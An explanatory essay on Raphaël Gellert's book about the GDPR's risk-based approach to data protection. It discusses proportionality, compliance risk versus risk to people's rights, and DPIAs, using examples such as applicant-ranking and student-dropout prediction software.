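# Raphaël Gellert's The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection: its argument, its reading of the GDPR and its bearing on AI regulation

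## The claim that data protection law was always a form of regulation

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. In the European Union it protects a fundamental right, set out in Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive when it began to apply in May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for that processing. Controllers must follow the data protection principles in Article 5, such as purpose limitation, which means collecting data for a stated purpose and keeping to it, and data minimisation, which means collecting no more than that purpose requires. Other articles set out what lawyers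 call the risk-based approach, under which controllers must assess the risks their processing creates for people and fit their measures to those risks.

While the EU was negotiating the GDPR, critics argued that the risk-based approach contradicts a fundamental right. They held a rights-based view, in which data protection rules apply in full to all processing, even when an organisation has judged the danger to be small. One critic was Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who headed the French data protection authority and chaired the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of Europe's national authorities. According to Winston Maxwell, writing on the law firm Hogan Lovells's data protection blog, she warned a French parliamentary commission that excessive reliance on risk could undermine fundamental rights. She said risk analysis was useful for allocating resources but should not change the rights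 themselves.

The Working Party as a body took the same view. In June 2014 Falque-Pierrotin (2014) sent the US State Department a statement that the Working Party had adopted a month earlier "to set the record straight". According to the statement, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data apply whatever the risk, and so do the data protection principles. The amount of work required of a controller may vary with the risk. A controller with small, simple, low-risk processing may need no impact assessment and can keep lighter records, though it must keep some. The Working Party was answering promoters of "big data" who wanted the law to regulate only harmful uses of data, not its collection.

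Even supporters of risk management admitted that the method was not ready. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), a paper from a law firm's think tank, described existing practice as often informal and unstructured, and found no consensus on which harms to individuals it was supposed to prevent. In *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law*, Quelle (2017) criticised the Working Party's compromise. She argued that one cannot accept that the law obliges controllers to calibrate their measures to risk and also deny that risk affects what the law demands of them.

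In the introduction to *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* (2020), the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert declines to treat the rights-based and risk-based approaches as irreconcilable opposites. He calls the risk-based approach "the latest avatar of a series of regulation models" and places the rights-based approach in the same series. Oxford University Press published the book in October 2020, when he was teaching at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Tomíšek (2022), in a Czech review, describes it as an expanded and updated version of Gellert's doctoral thesis and takes the relation between rights and risk to be its main theme. Gellert wrote the thesis, on the links between law, regulation and risk, at LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and completed it in 2017, according to the group's biography of him.

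### Risk and regulation

Gellert starts from a technical definition of risk, which combines the estimated likelihood of a harmful event with the estimated severity of its consequences. Risk management is the procedure for acting on these estimates. Gellert regards the 2009 edition of ISO 31000, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization, as its canonical text. An organisation that follows the standard describes its aims and circumstances, identifies what could go wrong, estimates likelihood and severity, and decides which risks it can accept. It then treats the others by giving up the activity, making the event less likely, reducing the consequences or sharing the loss with someone else, such as an insurer.

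ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation managing the risk. In data protection, however, the controller estimates the risk while other people bear the harm. The Working Party therefore wanted the estimate to depend on facts such as whether the data are sensitive, whether they concern minors and how many people they cover, and it wanted controllers to count effects as diffuse as a loss of social trust. Thibaut D'hulst, Malik Aouadi and Darek Kloza (2025) still listed understanding and assessing risk among the practical and conceptual challenges of EU data protection law.

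Gellert describes regulation as having three functions: setting the rules and safeguards an organisation must meet (standard setting), checking whether it meets them (monitoring), and making it change course if it does not (behaviour control). In the book's second chapter, Gellert applies these functions to the 1995 Directive to show that data protection law was regulation well before anyone called it "risk-based".

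The Directive's text supports Gellert's claim fairly readily. Articles 6 and 7 set standards by laying down the principles and the grounds on which processing is lawful. Three articles provided for monitoring. Article 18 required controllers to notify a national authority of their processing, Article 20 required advance checks on especially risky operations, and Article 28 gave the authority powers to investigate. Article 28 also let the authority order the erasure of data or ban processing, and Article 24 required member states to lay down sanctions. Gellert classes this as command and control, the model in which the state sets the rules, checks compliance and punishes breaches.

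The claim that data protection law was always a form of regulation is the safest step in Gellert's argument, but it establishes the least. Building codes and food hygiene rules would count as regulation by the same test. A defender of the rights-based approach can agree that the Directive regulated controllers and add that it did so to protect a right, which is a reason for holding the standards fixed. In the introduction, Gellert also argues that because the risk-based approach applies a model of regulation to data protection, data protection must always have had something to do with regulation. That doesn't follow, since a legislature can bring regulation into a field that had none. The claim therefore depends on the history in the chapter on the Directive, and even with that history, Gellert has yet to make the claim that would trouble the critics.

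### Proportionality as the common element

That claim concerns proportionality, the legal test of whether an interference with a right serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Gellert argues that law, regulation and risk management all work by weighing competing interests and attaching safeguards to the result. He breaks risk and regulation down into two balancing exercises each, with associated safeguards, and compares them in a grid with the proportionality test of the European Convention on Human Rights.

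There is ample support for the judge's half of the comparison. Tridimas (2023) writes that constitutional courts balance conflicting rights, principles and interests, and that this raises hard questions about how far judges should go. In Breyer v. Germany, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German law that required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) divide the Court's reasoning into pressing social need, suitability and proportionality, and stress how much weight it gave to Germany's "double door" rule, under which the body releasing the data and the body requesting them each need their own legal power. This safeguard helped to make the interference acceptable, much as a lock or a deletion schedule makes a risk acceptable.

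A shop that films its customers can serve as a test of the other half of the claim. Suppose it keeps recordings for thirty days and one camera covers the entrance to the fitting rooms. A customer sues. The court first asks whether preventing theft can justify filming people here at all. This depends on whether the aim is legitimate, whether cameras serve it, and whether locked cabinets would work as well. The court then asks whether the remaining intrusion is excessive, considering the sign on the door, who may watch the recordings and how long the shop keeps them. It might well allow the cameras on condition that the shop deletes recordings after three days and turns the camera by the fitting rooms away from the entrance.

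A risk manager looking at the same shop lists what could happen: an employee copies footage of a customer, the recordings leak, or a guard accuses the wrong person. She estimates how likely and how severe each event is, compares the total with what the shop loses to theft, and decides whether filming is worth it. If it is, she looks for ways to reduce the risk. Shorter storage leaves less to leak, and a different camera angle avoids recording the worst footage. She accepts the risk that remains. Like the legal analysis, hers has two weighings, with safeguards at the second, and may well arrive at the same three-day storage period. So far, Gellert's parallel holds in substance as well as in wording.

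The comparison gets weaker when one looks at what the court and the risk manager each weigh. For the court, filming a customer is already an interference that needs a justification, even if nothing ever leaks. The risk manager, who works for the shop, counts events that may or may not happen, so her list can omit a camera that works exactly as intended. They also differ on whether a large enough benefit can justify any measure. If a camera inside the fitting room cut theft sharply and its images were deleted within a minute, her calculation could favour it. A court could reject it without weighing the benefits, because Article 52 of the Charter protects the essence of each right against any limitation.

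The parallel faces a further difficulty. The Working Party says in its statement that a controller's own legitimate interest is "not relevant to the assessment of the risks for the data subjects". A separate legal test, in Article 7(f) of the Directive, weighs that interest against the interests of the people concerned. On this view, a risk assessment measures only the danger to data subjects. Gellert's scheme fits risk management as a whole, including the decision about whether to go ahead, better than it fits the assessment at its centre.

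Gellert's picture of the controller as a kind of judge later found some support at the EU's highest court. In a Bulgarian case about compensation after a cyberattack, Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the judges, said that controllers themselves balance rights when they choose security measures. The European Law Blog (2024) reports that the Court followed his opinion but reasoned more cautiously, reconciling a high level of protection with the fact that processing data always carries some risk. The Court therefore supports Gellert's view less clearly than the advocate general does.

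If all of this involves proportionality, the move from rights to risk is a change of regulatory model. Gellert describes it as a shift from the Directive's command and control to meta-regulation, in which the state hands regulatory tasks to the organisations it regulates and oversees how they perform them. The GDPR made this shift only in part. It kept the data protection principles, and Gellert argues in *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk* (2017) that the risk a controller assesses under it is the risk of breaking data protection law.

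This lets a lawyer ask who sets the standards, who checks them, and who decides when a safeguard is good enough, instead of whether data protection is about rights or about risk. The critics' objection still holds, though, because two models can both weigh interests and still differ on which things should not be weighed at all. That was the Working Party's concern when it insisted that rights hold at every level of risk. The labels "rights-based" and "risk-based" are, however, relative. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, a critique of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the GDPR as its example of a rights-based law.

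### From "always managed risks" to "always regulation"

Gellert (2015), in *Data protection: a risk regulation?*, started from risk rather than proportionality. He proposed reading data protection law as a framework for regulating risk, instead of explaining it in the usual terms of informational privacy. On that reading, the state sees that processing personal data is dangerous and writes rules to contain the danger, as it does with chemicals. He called this the regulation of risk and distinguished it from regulation through risk, where risk management becomes the method of regulating and organisations use it to make decisions. He hypothesised that the risk-based approach marked a shift to regulation through risk, and he was uneasy about it. The article's subtitle borrows the phrase "the risk management of everything" from the accounting scholar Michael Power, and much of the text discusses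 the dangers of that development.

In the same article, Gellert looked for another solution. If data protection is risk regulation, it might borrow from environmental law the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act against a serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. He offered only tentative answers about how this would work. Others have since taken the idea further. Von Grafenstein (2021), of the Berlin research institute HIIG, used concepts of risk regulation to clear up ambiguities in Article 8 of the Charter, and examined data protection laws for elements of the precautionary principle.

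A year later, Gellert (2016) shifted his emphasis, arguing in *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* that the rights-based and risk-based approaches are much more alike than their supporters admit. Both aim to manage the risks of processing, and both do it through two balancing tests, with risk-reducing measures (safeguards) attached to the second. They differ in timing, because the rights-based approach manages risks "from the outset once and for all", through rules the legislature fixes in advance, whereas the risk-based approach manages them case by case.

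There is good evidence that data protection law was always a form of regulation, and some of it comes from the other side of the debate. The Working Party had pointed out that risk already shaped the Directive's rules on security, prior checks and sensitive data such as health records. But it had also noted that words like "adequate", "reasonable" and "necessary" make the old principles scalable, which blurs Gellert's line between rules fixed once and for all and tailor-made decisions. The court in the shop case also tailored its decision. Quelle disputes the word "always". She argues that none of the controller's obligations were fully risk-based to begin with, and that the rights of individuals in Chapter III of the GDPR do not scale at all. Gellert himself had seen trouble in merging risks with rights. *A risk to a right?* (Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, 2016) considered how doing so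 might alter the meaning of both.

The slogan that data protection law was "always risk regulation" fits the articles better than the book. In the book, data protection law has always been a form of regulation, and law, regulation and risk management have proportionality in common. Risk management is the main tool of only the newest model of regulation. A reader can accept that the Directive was command-and-control regulation, with rules and penalties, but deny that anyone applying it was managing risks in the ISO sense. That position contradicts the title of the 2016 article but not the book's claim.

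The two texts also differ over how the risk-based approach affects the data protection principles. In 2016 Gellert described it as replacing data minimisation, purpose limitation and the other principles with an analysis of benefits and harms for each operation, which is roughly what the promoters of big data had asked for. In the book, Gellert attributes this more radical design to certain policy proposals and reads the GDPR as leaving the principles in force. This is the better reading of the statute as passed. It also makes rights and risk much easier to reconcile, since much of what the critics feared had not happened.

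### Whether rights are a matter of balancing

All of these versions assume that weighing interests is a proper way to think about a fundamental right. Bart van der Sloot, a privacy scholar at Tilburg University, criticised that assumption in *The Practical and Theoretical Problems with 'balancing'* (2016), which examined two judgments. Delfi v. Estonia, at the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a news site's liability for its readers' comments. Coty v. Stadtsparkasse, at the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a bank that refused to identify an account holder to a perfume company pursuing counterfeits. Van der Sloot concluded that balancing moves fundamental rights away from a deontological understanding, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and towards a utilitarian one, on which consequences decide. He warned that human rights frameworks could eventually become redundant.

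Van der Sloot calls balancing the standard approach courts take to disputes in privacy and data protection, which is close to what Gellert needs for the present day. But he disputes its history and merits, contrasting it with the original approach of most human rights frameworks, including the European Convention. If he is right, the proportionality that Gellert treats as fundamental to data protection law partly developed later, and current court practice cannot establish what the law has "always" been. The Directive's three regulatory functions would be unaffected. However, the link between law and risk management would be more recent than Gellert claims, and a defender of the older understanding could ask the courts to stop balancing.

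The two men argued the matter the following year in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, which published Gellert's *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (2017), a response to van der Sloot, and immediately after it van der Sloot's *Ten Questions about Balancing* (2017). Gellert kept the idea, and proportionality was one of the main points of his book three years later. But he also returned there to the difference between the two approaches. Tomíšek reports from the book's conclusion that the line between them may fade in practice, and that the difference may lie mostly in the ideas that guide how people carry out data protection as a whole.

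## How the book reads the GDPR: partial delegation and compliance risk

How far rights and risk diverge in practice depends on what the GDPR leaves controllers to decide. Gellert approaches this question in the book's third chapter through the faults of the earlier law, many of which he traces to two assumptions of command-and-control regulation. The first was that the threat of sanctions always works. The second was that legislators can easily tell which rules will produce the behaviour they want, and that organisations will then know how to apply them.

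Neither assumption held up well. Deterrence was often weaker than hoped, and controllers were unsure how to apply some of the Directive's provisions, a problem that new technology could make worse. The clearest failure was the duty to notify the authorities, which in principle applied whether or not the processing endangered anyone. According to Recital 89 of the GDPR, this duty was a burden and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data", so procedures that focus on high-risk processing should replace it.

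Meta-regulation was meant to correct both faults. The regulator relies less on punishment and more on discussing with the organisation how best to reach the law's goals. The organisation may also devise standards and safeguards itself. Gellert adds that an organisation with these responsibilities has to reframe its own activities as risk management.

However, the GDPR also greatly strengthened sanctions, as Yeung and Bygrave (2021) point out in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*. They describe the law as a hybrid of command and control, meta-regulation and design-based regulation, which builds legal requirements into technology. The statute mixes the old and new models more than Gellert's contrast between them suggests.

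### What controllers may decide

Gellert's central finding is that the GDPR shifts only partially to meta-regulation, because it gives controllers more responsibility for implementation while the legislature still sets the standards. Tomíšek, citing page 155 of the book, explains that a controller can use the risks of a particular case to decide how to carry out the measures the GDPR lays down, but not whether to carry them out. For example, a shop with a loyalty scheme may decide that deleting old purchase records once a year is enough, but it may not decide that the records are harmless and keep them forever.

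According to Tomíšek, Gellert does not regard this as a defect in itself, because a fundamental right can justify a general minimum standard. But he wants lawyers to examine the principles critically, since they may be less universally valid than they look. In his fifth chapter, he finds similar approaches in other laws, including Canada's PIPEDA and the Council of Europe's Convention 108+.

The provisions below use the 2016 wording. In *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it?*, Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues (2026) count three corrections to the GDPR, mostly of language and translation, before the first proposals to amend it in 2025. The Council of the EU's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), shows that governments were still negotiating changes in May 2026.

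The accountability principle in Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. The provision does not mention risk, and the duty applies to a village choir with a mailing list as well as to a hospital.

Article 24 introduces risk and turns accountability into a duty to act. The controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure, and be able to prove, that its processing complies with the GDPR. It must choose them in light of the circumstances of the processing and "the risks of varying likelihood and severity for the rights and freedoms" of people. Every controller must comply with the whole Regulation, but the measures needed to do so vary. The choir may need little more than one person in charge of the list and a note of the list's purpose, while the hospital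 will need written policies, staff training and regular checks.

Article 25 requires data protection by design: controllers must build the data protection principles into a system both when they choose the means of processing and during the processing itself. They take risk into account, along with the state of the art and the cost. The measures must still be "designed to implement data-protection principles", so a controller can reject a particular technique as too expensive but can't drop data minimisation. The article's second paragraph, on default settings, is stricter. By default a system must process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose", with no mention of cost or risk.

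Security fits Gellert's pattern less well. Article 32 requires controllers and processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf) to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". A simple password might be enough for the choir's list but far too weak for patient records. Tomíšek counts security among the measures that the GDPR fixes in advance. The GDPR does fix the duty to have security, but the controller has to work out the level, and can only do so by considering what a leak would do to people.

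Under Article 35, risk determines whether a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The controller must do one before any processing "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. In every DPIA, it must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures it plans against them. Those measures vary with the risks it finds. If it cannot reduce a high risk by reasonable means, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks. It can also ban the processing.

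The duty to report data breaches also depends on risk. A controller must tell the authority about a breach, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule that controllers decide how to comply, but never whether to comply, therefore holds for the GDPR's principles but not for all of its duties.

Yeung and Bygrave also disagree with Gellert about standard setting, in which they write that the GDPR relies heavily on organisations' active participation. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a standard. Article 5 lets a controller keep data no longer than "necessary", and the controller is the first to decide how many months that means. Gellert treats this decision as implementing a standard, whereas Yeung and Bygrave can treat it as helping to set one. They also use the regulation scholar Julia Black's definition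 of meta-regulation, under which regulators require organisations to develop their own compliance systems and to demonstrate that they comply. By that definition, the GDPR is full rather than partial meta-regulation.

Gellert's distinction still matters when someone challenges the controller's choice. An authority that thinks three years is too long can overrule the controller by applying a rule the controller neither wrote nor can change. But how a controller applies a rule can come close to deciding whether it applies. Quelle argues that the duty to fit measures to risk also entrusts controllers with second-guessing the legislature's rules in particular cases. If a controller judges a risk to be tiny and takes only token measures, the rule still applies but has little effect.

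### Compliance risk and data protection risk

Gellert derives his account of risk from this partial delegation. If the principles bind at every level of risk, the controller can't set any of them aside, whatever its assessment finds. It can choose only the measures for putting them into practice. To do so, it needs to know how likely its processing is to breach data protection law and how severe the consequences would be. Gellert calls this combination compliance risk. Tomíšek finds the argument persuasive. In his summary of page 198, harms to people's rights enter the assessment only secondarily, as the impact of each possible breach.

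Companies often use "compliance risk" to mean the risk to themselves, such as fines, claims for compensation and a damaged reputation. Gellert is concerned instead with the consequences for the people whose data these companies process. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, say that the GDPR is not directly concerned with compliance risk, but they use the term in the companies' sense, so their statement is not about compliance risk as Gellert means it.

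Gellert uses the term "data protection risk" for what organisations would have assessed if the GDPR had fully adopted meta-regulation. The legislature would set the goal of protecting people, and each controller would use risk management to decide on both the standards and the measures. Purpose limitation would then be an optional safeguard, which a controller could leave out where it didn't help.

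Software for ranking job applicants shows the difference. A logistics firm receives more applications for warehouse jobs than its recruiters can read, so it buys a program that uses the records of past employees to rank applicants by their likely performance. Recruiters invite people from the top of the list to interview. The firm must carry out a DPIA because Article 35(3) covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions significantly affecting them. Recital 75 lists predicting someone's performance at work among the processing that may create risks.

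A team assessing compliance risk would check the program against the GDPR's rules. It would ask whether the firm may train the program on old personnel files collected to manage staff. Under Article 6(4), the answer may depend on how closely the two purposes are linked and how the new use could affect people. The team might find that the program also takes in applicants' addresses and hobbies, which it doesn't need to predict performance. That would almost certainly breach data minimisation. The team would also notice that nobody opens the applications at the bottom of the list, which could breach Article 22's restriction on significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

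For each likely breach, the team would then ask what could happen to applicants. Addresses can stand in for ethnic origin, so collecting them needlessly could lead the firm to reject people because of where their families come from. The firm might remove the addresses and hobbies, tell applicants about the ranking, set a date for deleting unsuccessful applications, and have recruiters read low-ranked applications with the power to overrule the program. It could not keep the extra data on the grounds that they were harmless.

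A team assessing data protection risk would start by asking which applicants might lose a job they could have done well and whether the program might shut out a whole group. It would weigh these harms against benefits such as quicker answers and less dependence on a recruiter's mood. The team might remove the addresses as well, or it might keep them and store rejected applications for years to check whether the program disadvantages people from certain districts. The method would allow this if the checks prevented more harm than the storage caused. Under the GDPR, the firm would have to show that it had a lawful ground for these checks and needed the data for them. The freedom the risk-based method gives firms could also hurt applicants, since a firm that thought misuse unlikely could collect whatever it liked.

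### Harm without a breach

The wording of Article 35 is a problem for Gellert's account. As Claudia Quelle noted in 2015, the article refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which suggests that following the data protection principles and reducing risks to rights are two separate tasks. In a DPIA, the controller must also assess necessity and proportionality separately from risks to people. The harms in recital 75, including discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation, are effects on people rather than breaches of the GDPR. Kloza and colleagues report the objection that equating risk with non-compliance goes "against both the wording and the role of the concept".

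Gellert replies that harms to rights are the consequences of non-compliance. In his 2017 paper, he set out to show that an approach limited to compliance can still take account of all the fundamental rights that processing affects. When a controller breaks data protection law, people may suffer discrimination or lose their privacy, and the controller must consider those effects when it decides whether to go ahead with the processing. He developed the point in *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), where he argued that lower compliance means more serious consequences for people's rights. He rejected the view that compliance and risk are strictly separate.

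The GDPR gives Gellert some support. Recital 84 presents the DPIA as a way "to enhance compliance", and Article 36 lets the authority step in when processing would infringe the GDPR, "in particular where the controller has insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". But this phrase also creates a difficulty for him. If failing to deal with a risk to people can itself be a breach, the controller must assess that risk before it can tell whether it complies. The same is true of security under Article 32. Nobody can estimate how likely a hospital's security is to fall short of the law without first asking what a leak would do to patients. Gellert partly accepts this in his 2017 paper, where he allows that looking at possible violations of rights helps to settle what compliance means in practice, but this means that harms to people are no longer secondary.

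The derivation of compliance risk also leaves room for other readings. Gellert calls it the only notion of risk that can reconcile partial delegation with making organisations manage risk, but a law can impose fixed rules and also require an organisation to look for dangers those rules don't cover. Workplace safety law commonly requires an employer both to fit the guards prescribed for a machine and to look for hazards that no rule covers. Article 35 could work the same way, with the principles as a minimum and the assessment of risks to people as an additional duty.

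The two readings give different results when processing is lawful but still does harm. Suppose the logistics firm has taken all the measures above. Its program gives a low rank to people who have changed jobs often, because past employees with such records tended to leave early. The prediction is accurate, applicants know about it, and a recruiter checks the results. Then most other employers in the area buy the same program. People who have changed jobs often now rank near the bottom of these employers' lists and can't get work. This is a "significant economic or social disadvantage" of the kind recital 75 describes, though no single employer has clearly broken a rule. An assessment of compliance risk can't link the harm to a breach, and Gellert's reply, as it stands, doesn't cover the case.

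A broad reading of the principles could extend the reply, since Article 5 requires processing to be fair. *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Quelle, 2018), a republished version of her 2017 chapter, cites recital 71, which links fair processing in automated decisions to preventing discriminatory effects. If shutting people out of the local job market is unfair, the firm is in breach after all and the harm counts. But the firm would have to recognise the harm before it could call its processing unfair, and a team that checks only its own firm's conduct may never look at what other employers are doing.

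Gellert warns at the end of his 2018 article that the definition of risk is "somewhat irrelevant" and that the methodology, and the type of risk it involves, matter most. In the hiring case, a team with a broad idea of fairness might find the problem under either definition, but the definition still affects what an authority can demand. If the DPIA is about risks to people, the authority can fault the firm for leaving the harm out of its assessment, whereas if it is about compliance risk, the authority must first show which rule the firm was likely to break.

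Quelle sees more promise in the broader reading. She thinks the risk-based approach, if controllers and authorities handle it properly, could move data protection away from ticking boxes and towards protecting rights in substance. The firm would then have to deal with the harm to people with patchy work histories even if its processing followed every rule. She worries that the approach relies on controllers to define this better kind of compliance. In this example, the controller is the firm, which bought the program to save its recruiters' time.

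## The limits of risk management and the book's reception

Firms left to assess risks themselves may not do it well. In his seventh chapter, Gellert argues that the risk-based approach creates new problems while trying to solve those of command-and-control regulation, partly because it relies on risk management as its main tool. Some of these problems lie in the methods used to assess and manage risks. Others concern cooperation between regulators and the organisations they regulate, or what happens inside those organisations once the law requires them to manage risks.

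### Two assessors and one risk

Recital 76 of the GDPR calls for an objective assessment of risk, but Gellert doubts that any assessment can be fully objective. As Tomíšek reports from page 37 of the book, the assessor first chooses which risks to consider, then gives each a weight for likelihood and severity, often with no objective basis for the figure.

Suppose a college wants software that predicts which students are likely to drop out and shows their names to tutors. Two members of staff assess the risk that a tutor will give up on a listed student. Each rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two, and the college treats a product of 8 or more as a high risk. The first assessor rates likelihood at 2, because the tutors have been trained, and severity at 3, because a student could lose the chance of a degree, for a product of 6. The second agrees about severity but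 rates likelihood at 3, because any one of the college's sixty tutors could give up on a student, for a product of 9. If the scores describe the risk that remains after the college has taken its precautions, the college can go ahead under the first assessment, but under the second it must take further precautions or consult the data protection authority.

Neither assessor has made a mistake. They know the same facts but disagree about what "likely" means when any of sixty people could do the damage. The multiplication is also questionable, because an almost certain nuisance and a very improbable disaster both score 4, and few people would treat the two alike. Both assessors have also left out the student who sees her own name on the list and gives up without any tutor being involved. Assessing compliance risk instead wouldn't settle the matter, because they could disagree just as easily about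 how likely it is that showing the names to every tutor breaches data minimisation.

Kloza and colleagues also think risk assessment can't be fully objective, because knowledge is scarce, people differ in their attitudes to risk, and assessors tend to conclude that they have done enough. They therefore argue that a controller must make a reasonable effort to identify risks, but shouldn't be liable merely because it missed one that later materialised. This is fair to controllers, but it means an authority has to criticise the controller's effort rather than simply point to the harm.

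Kloza and colleagues propose to address omitted risks with a shared database of things that have gone wrong or could go wrong, which assessors would search by type of data, technology and people affected. One sample entry, "abduction", records the danger that a company owner and his family could be kidnapped while travelling in Africa. It comes from a case at the EU's Court of Justice about public registers of company owners. Such a database might have led the college's assessors to consider the discouraged student. Past cases could also inform their estimates, but choosing between 2 and 3 would still require judgement. Kloza and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of likelihood and severity to later research.

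### Whether organisations can judge their own risks

Meta-regulation depends on the idea that an organisation understands its own activities better than a regulator does. According to Tomíšek, Gellert questions whether organisations are always best equipped to assess the risks of their processing and choose suitable measures (p. 233). He also points to bad experiences in the financial sector, where the approach was applied and enforced too liberally (p. 236).

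Yeung and Bygrave give a fuller account of the financial case, based on the work of Julia Black. Supervisors in the United Kingdom had relied on firms' internal controls, assuming that the firms' interests matched the regulator's goals and that firms were competent to run the controls. The 2008 crisis showed that both assumptions could be false, and Black described the result as "myth-based" regulation. Yeung and Bygrave see a real risk that data protection impact assessments will become myth-based too.

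If anything, the comparison with banks is too favourable to data protection. Banks could lose their own money by misjudging loans, so they had a reason to assess them correctly, and many still got them wrong. The college has less reason to get its assessment right, because it loses much less than the student does if she gives up her degree.

Fines can supply some of the missing incentive. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined two airports over inadequate impact assessments, and its Dutch counterpart fined the national police for not doing an assessment before sending camera cars through Rotterdam to check social distancing. Kloza and colleagues cite these and other cases as evidence that authorities increasingly rely on risk-based tools when enforcing the law.

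But data protection authorities have to read the assessments, and Yeung and Bygrave describe many authorities as chronically short of staff and money. The GDPR also gives each authority more than twenty tasks, some of which conflict. For example, an authority is supposed to promote data protection and also apply the law without bias. Many companies want clearer guidance from the authorities but may suspect that it favours privacy. These problems make it hard to build the cooperation that meta-regulation needs. The authorities can still enforce the data protection principles, whatever an assessment concludes.

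The most common failing inside organisations is treating risk assessment as a routine task. Kloza and colleagues describe assessors who tick boxes on a form that someone else has filled in, rate severity but forget likelihood, or list as a "risk" something that is certain to happen. They partly blame poor free templates. Stockreiter's *Shifting Narratives and Regulatory Principles in EU Data Policy*, a study based partly on interviews with officials and campaigners, reports a similar complaint. An expert from the digital rights network EDRi said that risk assessments often shift responsibility to controllers and "can lead to superficial compliance exercises".

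Some companies err in the other direction and carry out an impact assessment for every operation because they can't tell which ones are high-risk, according to reports that Yeung and Bygrave cite. This wastes the effort that the risk-based approach was supposed to save, and probably leaves less attention for the few operations that need it.

### What reviewers and scholars have made of the book

The book seems to have received few reviews. Tomíšek's five-page review in the Czech journal *Revue pro právo a technologie* may be the only full one. Tomíšek is an attorney at ROWAN LEGAL and was a doctoral student at Masaryk University in Brno when he wrote it. He recommends the book to academics and practitioners, and particularly values its thorough analysis of the risk-based approach, its reading of the GDPR and Gellert's willingness to criticise the approach he describes.

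He also likes the way Gellert connects data protection to corporate governance, and observes from practice that many organisations still manage data protection risks separately from all the others. A college like the one above might have a risk register that covers fire, fraud and falling enrolment but never includes the data protection officer's findings.

Tomíšek's other observation, that many organisations covered by the GDPR have neither the expertise nor the money to assess and manage their risks, is more damaging. He offers it in support of Gellert's doubts, but it also affects the part of the GDPR that Gellert treats as workable. Even partial delegation requires a controller to choose measures that fit its risks, and a small firm that can't assess those risks will copy someone else's measures or do very little. Tomíšek doesn't pursue the point. He disputes almost nothing in the book,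 and accepts the argument for compliance risk without discussing the main objection to it, which is the wording of Article 35.

Yeung and Bygrave are more independent readers. They cite the book for the idea that the GDPR is a regulatory regime, meaning an organised attempt to change behaviour for a set purpose. They also cite it when they describe the GDPR's basic structure as command and control, a label Gellert attaches mainly to the 1995 Directive. The label can apply to both laws if the legislature kept standard setting for itself, as he argues. They credit Gellert and his co-authors as the exception in a field where scholars have made strikingly little effort to analyse what "risk" refers to.

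Yeung and Bygrave, however, do not take sides on compliance risk. They call Gellert's question about Article 35, from his 2018 article, a "conundrum" and start instead from the nature of rights. They illustrate ordinary risk assessment with a borrowed example, a lake with a hundred fish and a water treatment that is toxic to them. A projected loss of 20% means twenty dead fish, which can be weighed against the benefits of clean water. Fundamental rights have no such unit. Violations may differ in scale or culpability, but Yeung and Bygrave regard every one as a serious moral wrong and reject any simple ranking from trivial to grave.

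Their solution is to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Suppose a company plans to have its smart home assistants record everything people say, to profile them for advertising. Yeung and Bygrave think this clearly violates fundamental rights, so it also breaches the GDPR's principle of lawfulness, fairness and transparency and can't go ahead. Article 35 is mainly for cases where it is uncertain whether the processing would violate a right. The more likely and severe the violation, the stricter the safeguards must be. The controller has to consider the rights of everyone the processing might affect, including people whose data it doesn't hold.

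They are therefore closer to Gellert than their refusal to discuss compliance risk suggests. Both hold that risk determines how strict the safeguards must be, not whether rights apply. Both also connect violations of rights to breaches of the GDPR, but in opposite orders. Gellert has the controller look for breaches and then ask how they would affect people. They have it look for violations of rights, and they count a clear violation as a breach. Their order deals better with harm that no specific rule covers, as in the hiring example, because a controller that starts with the people affected has at least some chance of noticing it.

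It also demands more of controllers, as Yeung and Bygrave admit. Fundamental rights are abstract, and private organisations have little experience with them because the main human rights instruments primarily bind states. Here they cite the book again for the point that the GDPR's guidance deals mostly with the sources of risk and offers little on its consequences or on methods for assessing harm. A college can learn from Article 35 that large-scale profiling is dangerous, but not how serious the harm is to a student who is written off.

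Kloza and colleagues cite *A risk to a right?* and Gellert's 2018 article, but not the book. Their footnote to the objection against equating risk with non-compliance cites the 2018 article, which is odd because Gellert rejected a strict separation of the two there. They may have cited it only for his definition of non-compliance risk.

Their own classification conflicts with Gellert's account less than that objection does. It includes "formal" consequences for individuals, meaning possible breaches of the data protection principles or of people's rights under the GDPR, whether or not anyone suffers harm. They allow that such breaches can count as risks to rights, alongside "substantive" consequences such as discrimination or financial loss. Gellert's breaches therefore have a place in their scheme, but an assessor can count substantive harms without first finding a breach.

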